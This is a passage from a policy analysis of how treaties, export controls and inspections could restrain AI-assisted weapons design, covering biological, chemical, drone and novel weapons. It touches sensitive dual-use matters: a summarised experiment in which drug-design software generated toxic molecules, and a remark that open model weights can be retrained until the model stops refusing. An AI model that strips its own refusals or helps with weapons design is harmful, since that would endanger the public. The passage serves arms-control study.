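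Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with people who needed them. American export law exempts research that scientists intend to publish, so removing the sensitive details could have brought those details under licensing. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

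The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. His institution, Erasmus MC, challenged the requirement. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the government could require a licence, and that the exemptions for basic research and public information did not apply. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence was required.

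A government that can require an export licence for a manuscript can stop a dangerous paper before anyone outside the country reads it. But the Dutch officials who had this power let the paper through, and the American board changed its mind within four months, because the same findings could help both defenders and attackers. These officials had only two papers to consider. If AI systems produced hundreds of comparable results a year, officials would face the same difficult judgment every day or two. The rules also differ between countries. A manuscript that needs a licence in Rotterdam may need none in Wisconsin, where submitting it to a journal makes it exempt.

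### The American rule on model weights

Licensing each manuscript does little good if the recipient can use a model to produce new designs. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the models themselves. It covered the weights of certain closed-weight models (those whose developers do not release the weights), with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations during training.

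A developer can count operations, so this threshold was much clearer than one based on what a model might invent. But it was a crude measure of danger, because a small model trained on specialised biological data could fall below the limit and still be more useful to a weapons designer than a large general one.

The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one. Requiring a license for a model that a foreign buyer could match for free would have made little sense. But the exemption meant that every powerful open release would have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled.

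Developers never had to comply with the rule. Their deadline was 15 May 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed the entry for model weights along with most of the framework (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

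The new rule focuses on computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not covered, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS (2026) now says that remote computing must not be used to get around limits on shipping chips.

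This could make it harder for a foreign rival to train a powerful design model, but it does not stop anyone from downloading one that a developer has released. A model built specifically for weapons design might still need an export licence, as software directly related to defence articles, but a general model that is good at weapons design probably would not.

The EU had no equivalent control on weights, and the 2025 update of its export list did not add one. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to protect those models against theft, but does not forbid releasing the weights.

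### Four months and three and a half years

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. The median treaty discussed earlier took three and a half years from first talks to entry into force. If diplomats started work when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, and an open model matched it four months later, the treaty would take effect more than three years after anyone could download a model with that ability. Even the novichok amendment took 27 months, nearly seven times as long as the gap between open and closed models.

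Epoch's estimate concerns general ability, though, and nobody has published a comparable figure for weapons design. The gap there could be longer, because developers of open models may leave dangerous data out of training and the most useful laboratory results may be private. Even so, an attacker might get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, because a closed model's developer can block dangerous answers, whereas someone who has an open model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing.

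The gap also depends on companies continuing to release strong models. A government could require tests before release, or forbid the release of models that fail them. But users could still download a foreign model unless the other countries with capable developers did the same.

### Cheap designs and expensive weapons

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, argues that the danger will grow even if the best models stay closed. It starts from the claims that AI systems will be able to design cheap and highly lethal weapons, and that the price of the software that does this will keep falling. Small groups would then gain abilities that only states have had. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year, as in the forecast discussed earlier, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $400,000 in five years and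 $15,000 in eight.

The usual reply is that a design is only part of a weapon's cost. Suppose two weapons cost $10 million each, and expertise accounts for $9 million of the first but only $1 million of the second. If AI made expertise free, the first would cost $1 million and the second would still cost $9 million. The essay accepts this for nuclear weapons, which need enriched material and large factories however good the advice is. Its main concern is biological, chemical and cyber weapons, for which it describes expertise as the main obstacle.

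The essay's leading example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995. The cult was rich, but its biological weapons failed and the agent it used on the subway was impure. The essay attributes this to a lack of technical understanding, which an AI system could have supplied. But one of its footnotes suggests that knowledge was not the only obstacle. The cult had earlier made a purer agent, then destroyed the plant after an accidental spill because its leaders feared that the police would notice. Good advice might have prevented the spill, but the cult would still have needed a plant, which the police could have found.

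The protection these physical barriers offer depends on the weapon. They may be fairly weak against the unlisted chemical, because inspectors rely heavily on monitoring known ingredients. According to the essay, AI could help people avoid those ingredients, much as makers of synthetic drugs have turned to common industrial chemicals. The self-replicating organism requires little material but a great deal of laboratory skill, and mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices with such work in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

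The drone swarm has the strongest physical barrier. The essay calculates that a standard shipping container could hold over 20 million bee-sized drones, so they would be easy to transport, but even at $10 each they would cost $200 million, not counting the factory. Nobody can say whether the new-effect device would need a rare material or only parts from an electronics shop.

### What a ban could add

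Most weapons still need physical work, so even an imperfect ban on spreading designs could be useful. It could prohibit publishing or possessing a design, or helping others develop a weapon.

States have already accepted the first of these prohibitions for chemical and biological weapons. Both conventions forbid parties to help anyone make them, so a party that gave another state a design for the unlisted chemical would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. Security Council resolution 1540 adds duties concerning non-state actors. No general rule of this kind covers drones or weapons based on new physical effects.

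A treaty could fill that gap by forbidding parties to transfer designs for a new weapon class until they had agreed on how to treat it. The leading state might accept this rule more readily than a ban on the weapon, because it could keep its invention and stop others from getting it. States without the weapon would object to the rule for the same reason.

A ban on publication would meet more resistance. American law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the person intends them to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends this. Someone who posts a file publicly may have no particular recipient in mind. The law on nuclear weapons is stricter and treats design information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In principle, this law could also cover a design that an AI system produced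 unprompted.

In 1979, the US government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but that did not help once someone else had worked out the design. A newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

Possession is even harder to prohibit fairly. In Britain, people commit an offence if they have information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. If an AI system generated thousands of candidate drugs, a chemist might possess the formula for a weapon without realising it. A fair law would have to require that the possessor knew what the file was for, and prosecutors would often struggle to prove that.

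The American cases suggest where free expression would limit such bans. Under Krause's test, a file that only makes a machine produce a weapon has a weak claim to count as speech, while an article explaining how the weapon works has a strong one. Model weights are harder to classify because almost nobody reads them, but researchers do exchange models to study them. Even code that counts as speech can be restricted. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed.

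A ban could draw a similar line, covering machine-ready files and complete production instructions but not general findings. It would still restrict some useful science, because other researchers need detailed methods to check a result. Journals could apply the ban before publication, with advice from expert reviewers. Operators of websites where anyone can upload files have no such reviewers and would have to rely on screening software, which does badly with unfamiliar designs.

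## Verifying a ban when design happens in computation

A ban on designing a weapon does little to restrain a determined state if nobody can find out what its laboratories are doing. Inspectors have done best when a weapon leaves something to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly identify a file that contains a weapon design, or the AI system that produced it. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods can't yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

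### What outsiders could see at each stage

A weapons programme becomes easier to see as it moves from files to objects, and harder to explain away.

| Stage | What outsiders might observe | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Electricity use, chip purchases, recruitment | Almost any commercial or scientific computing |
| Laboratory work | Orders for chemicals, DNA or instruments; rooms built to contain dangerous agents | Medicine, pesticides, ordinary engineering |
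| Testing | Explosions, flights, radiation, unusual activity at a test range | Safety trials, though few for a large outdoor test |
| Production | Factories, bulk materials, deliveries | Civilian goods made on the same machines |
| Deployment | Storage sites, special units, training, protective equipment | Few |

Outsiders have occasionally detected a weapons programme while it was still mostly theory. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer scientists would have to stop publishing, and this kind of clue may disappear.

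The four test cases become visible at different stages. Other states would probably notice the drone swarm's factories, although they might mistake the drones for a civilian product. A small team could take the unlisted chemical or the self-replicating organism from design to finished weapon inside one building. Foreign intelligence agencies might record a test of the new-effect device without realising that a weapon had caused what they measured.

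### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Verifying a ban depends on more than what satellites can photograph. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without exposing a state's other secrets. Two features of a technology affect how hard this is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether civilian and military versions are developed in the same way, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

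The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon will also learn about many others and about commercial products. Even states that are obeying the treaty then have good reason to keep inspectors out.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often manage without them (warships between the world wars) |
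| Hard to tell apart | States need inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear material) | States need inspections and cannot tolerate them (anti-satellite weapons, cyberweapons, drones) |

The history of long-range rockets illustrates the theory. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections of both, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

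By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites supported many military and commercial activities. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Any sign of a system's purpose is hidden in its code, and an inspector who could read the code might learn secrets about every other product and weapon that relies on similar AI.

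Automated weapons research is an extreme case. The same model in the same building can switch from designing a medicine to designing a poison with only a new instruction. An inspector who could read a defence ministry's instructions to its AI systems would probably also learn about its plans for tanks, radar and submarines.

The theory has a good deal of evidence behind it, but its prediction about AI has less. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, and only five were ever in the worst category. They limited the study to weapons and the vehicles that carry them, which excluded technologies that merely support weapons or help produce them. The prediction about AI is therefore an extrapolation from other kinds of technology.

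A technology's position can also change, as the history of rockets shows, and governments could try to change it on purpose. A treaty might require each party to do all its computer-aided weapons design at a few declared sites, separate from civilian computing. Any such work found elsewhere would then be evidence of a breach, though someone would still have to find it.

### Monitoring explosions and inspecting factories

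The comprehensive nuclear test ban avoids the need to inspect computers by prohibiting explosions rather than weapon design. Its monitoring network, planned to include more than 300 stations and laboratories, detects radioactive particles and shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air. Weapons scientists may still simulate warheads, and the United States maintains its arsenal this way, using data from more than 1,000 past tests. India refused to sign the treaty partly because it thought states with such data and powerful computers could keep improving their warheads.

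A test ban limits how confident designers can be in a new weapon, though this matters more for some weapons than others. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was simple enough that its builders never tested a complete one beforehand. If AI systems make simulations more reliable, more designs may become usable without a test, and the ban will restrain designers less.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Parties declare certain plants and what they do there, and OPCW inspectors check whether the declarations are true. Inspectors can examine equipment, read production records and take samples. In a normal year, the organisation plans about 240 industry inspections among the roughly 5,000 plants subject to inspection.

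Inspections of declared plants do little to find hidden ones, so the convention also lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would be embarrassed and might face a request in return.

The rules for challenge inspections are also poorly suited to computational design. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, a state may propose measures such as covering sensitive equipment and logging off its computers. These rules were sensible in 1993, when evidence of a chemical weapon was likely to be in tanks and pipes. In a building where AI systems design weapons, however, logging off the computers could hide all the evidence.

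### The biological convention's missing system

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that the proposed measures would put defence and company secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats, or, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, that they would reveal both too much and too little.

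The subject stayed deadlocked until 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

At that session, in August 2026, the Brazilian chair told delegates that AI systems were already designing viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the group's draft report by the last day, including almost all of the part on verification. They remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

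The group has made less progress than the percentage suggests. The verification paragraphs that delegates were still settling in August are about what later discussions might cover, so agreeing on them would not create any inspectors. Every agreed passage also depends on the group accepting the whole report, and it has one session left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

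During these talks, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in his remarks. Eleven months later, American delegates in Geneva were still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

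AI could help inspectors even if it cannot replace them. Shaw and colleagues suggest that it could spot changes in satellite images of sensitive sites and combine weak signs, such as purchasing patterns, orders for biological materials and the use of remote laboratories. Inspectors could also explore a digital model of a site before they visit, to prepare better questions. These tools would help most once a programme had started to buy or build things, because a ministry that only ran simulations would produce few signs to detect.

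### Counting chips and checking workloads

Several researchers have proposed ways to verify agreements on AI itself. Most were meant to limit the training of very large models, and they rely on such training needing many specialised chips.

Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. A treaty organisation could register each chip and then check at random that it was where its owner said. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly moves 1,000 elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The register would not cover the many chips sold before it began, or any that a state made secretly.

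States could also declare their large data centres. Other states could check the declarations against satellite images, because the biggest centres use as much electricity as a city and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A smaller centre is much easier to hide, since a thousand advanced chips draw somewhat more than a megawatt, about as much as a large hospital.

Checking workloads means finding out what the chips are computing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. An owner who had trained a larger or different model than they declared would struggle to produce a matching log.

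People who work in a weapons programme often know things that inspecting its computers cannot reveal. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the secret Soviet biological programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that outsiders had only suspected. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov went public about the novichok programme in 1992 and was arrested. A treaty could give such people a confidential way to contact inspectors and a promise of asylum. California's 2025 law on large AI developers already protects employees who report catastrophic risks. However, while the Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of potential informants, an automated one could employ a few dozen people, chosen partly for their loyalty.

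### Whether inspectors could recognise weapons design

Rerunning a computation can prove that a data centre ran the program it declared, but not what the program was for. An inspector needs to know that purpose to tell weapons design from drug design.

Even the purpose of a computational search may be ambiguous. Drug companies routinely predict toxicity in order to avoid it, while pesticide makers want chemicals that are toxic to some species. A search that rewarded harm to people would be strong evidence of a weapons programme, but a violator would not need to run one openly. An ordinary drug search also generates candidates that the company rejects because they look too poisonous, and a weapons programme could keep those candidates.

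The other weapons are no easier to recognise. Software that coordinates drones over a farm has much in common with software that coordinates them in an attack. A simulation of the new-effect device would look like an ordinary physics simulation.

Secrecy also makes verification harder, because no company would let foreign inspectors read its research. A screening program could run inside the data centre and report only whether a workload had passed or needed a closer look. Both sides would have to trust the program, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the data centre's owner was giving it real records.

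Many design runs are also too small to attract attention. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had their drug-design software seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on the company's own server, the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, which is very little computation by the standards of AI training. The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be at least as toxic. Nobody made the new molecules, so the predictions may have been wrong.

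General models would not need much more computation. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters that wrote a billion tokens about a weapon would use about 2 × 10^20 operations. The threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights, 10^26, is half a million times higher. A data centre could repeat this 10,000 times and use a fiftieth of that threshold.

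Some weapons research would need large amounts of computing, for example to train a specialised model or simulate a complicated physical effect in detail. Limits on large-scale computing could slow that work. They would do almost nothing to stop a state from using an existing model to search for an unlisted chemical.

### False alarms and follow-up inspections

Suppose a treaty organisation nevertheless found a screening method that worked fairly well. The organisation monitors 1,000 sites, five of which hide a weapons programme. The method raises an alarm at 80% of the sites with a programme and 5% of the sites without one.

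| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a programme | 5 | 4 |
| Innocent | 995 | about 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 54 |

Only about one alarm in 13 is real, and one hidden programme raises no alarm. Accusations based on an alarm alone would almost always be false, so states would soon ignore them.

Applying a second, equally accurate but independent check to the 54 sites would leave about three guilty sites and two or three innocent ones. More than half of the remaining suspicions would be justified, but the two checks together would have missed nearly two of the five programmes. This improvement depends on the checks being independent, and a vaccine laboratory that works with dangerous toxins might look suspicious on both for the same reason.

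Verification can deter cheating without finding every site. If one government owned all five sites, and each had a 36% chance of getting past both checks, the government would have less than a 1% chance of keeping all of them hidden. This calculation assumes that each site's chances are independent, but a government that discovered one good way to deceive the screening would use it at every site.

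A follow-up inspection would have to be fast. Clearing out a factory takes days or weeks and may still leave traces. In 2003, international inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples. But an operator can delete a file in seconds, and if the deletion is thorough enough, nothing will remain. The treaty would therefore need to require sites to keep records they could not secretly alter, preferably with a copy or digital fingerprint held elsewhere.

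Inspectors would also need the right to see the instructions people gave the AI system, the scores it used to rank designs, and a sample of what it produced. They would have to interview staff in private and compare their accounts with orders placed at laboratories and workshops. Access to undeclared sites would be essential, because a government hiding a programme would avoid the sites it expects inspectors to visit.

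These powers go well beyond what states accepted for chemical plants. A compromise might let inspectors search a site's records on their own sealed computer while the host's experts watch, with only the finding leaving the building. The 54 inspections would be manageable, since the OPCW plans more than four times as many for industry each year. It is much more doubtful that governments would tolerate even a few such visits to their most advanced laboratories.

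### Leaving design unverified

States could instead concentrate on the stages that outsiders can observe. A treaty would ban testing, production and deployment, much as the nuclear test ban prohibits explosions, without requiring inspections of computers. Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise managing what states do with technologies like AI rather than trying to limit who has them. They acknowledge that other states may then be able to respond only after the damage is done.

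The treaty could still ban design without providing any way to check compliance. An unverified ban gives honest officials a reason to refuse orders to break it and gives whistleblowers a violation to report. It also puts states that obey it at a disadvantage against states that don't, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

This fallback suits some weapons much better than others. It works reasonably well for the drone swarm if inspectors can tell a military production line from a civilian one, because the swarm is harmless until somebody builds it in huge numbers. It may work for the new-effect device if engineers need a large outdoor test to find out whether the device functions. The unlisted chemical is harder because it can be produced on such a small scale.

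The main danger is that a party could prepare everything that inspectors don't check. It could keep finished designs, factory instructions and trained staff, then start building the weapon whenever it chose. Suppose a weapon normally takes three years to design, two to test and one to produce, or six in total. A state with a finished design would need only three, or little more than one if good simulations had replaced most of the tests. Its rivals might notice only when production began. The biological and chemical conventions both allow a party to leave on about three months' notice, so the state might not have to violate the ban for long.

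If several states kept such designs, a crisis could start a race to build the weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about general disarmament in the early 1960s. Disarmed states would still know how to make weapons, and each might rush to rearm for fear that another would finish first. In the 1980s, the writer Jonathan Schell argued more hopefully that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would deter states from breaking an agreement to abolish them, because a cheat could expect its rivals to rearm within weeks.

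Whether stored designs for a new weapon make states more cautious or encourage them to build first depends mainly on how long the weapon takes to build and how soon others would notice. If production takes years and happens in large factories, no state gains much by starting first, and stored designs may make everyone more cautious. If it takes a few weeks in an ordinary building, the first state to start could have the weapon before others responded. A treaty could give other states more time to respond by requiring longer notice of withdrawal, or by letting inspectors monitor whichever component takes longest to make.

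None of this helps much with the self-replicating organism. Once a laboratory has made one living sample from the design, it can grow the rest, so almost no time passes between the last uninspected stage and a usable weapon.
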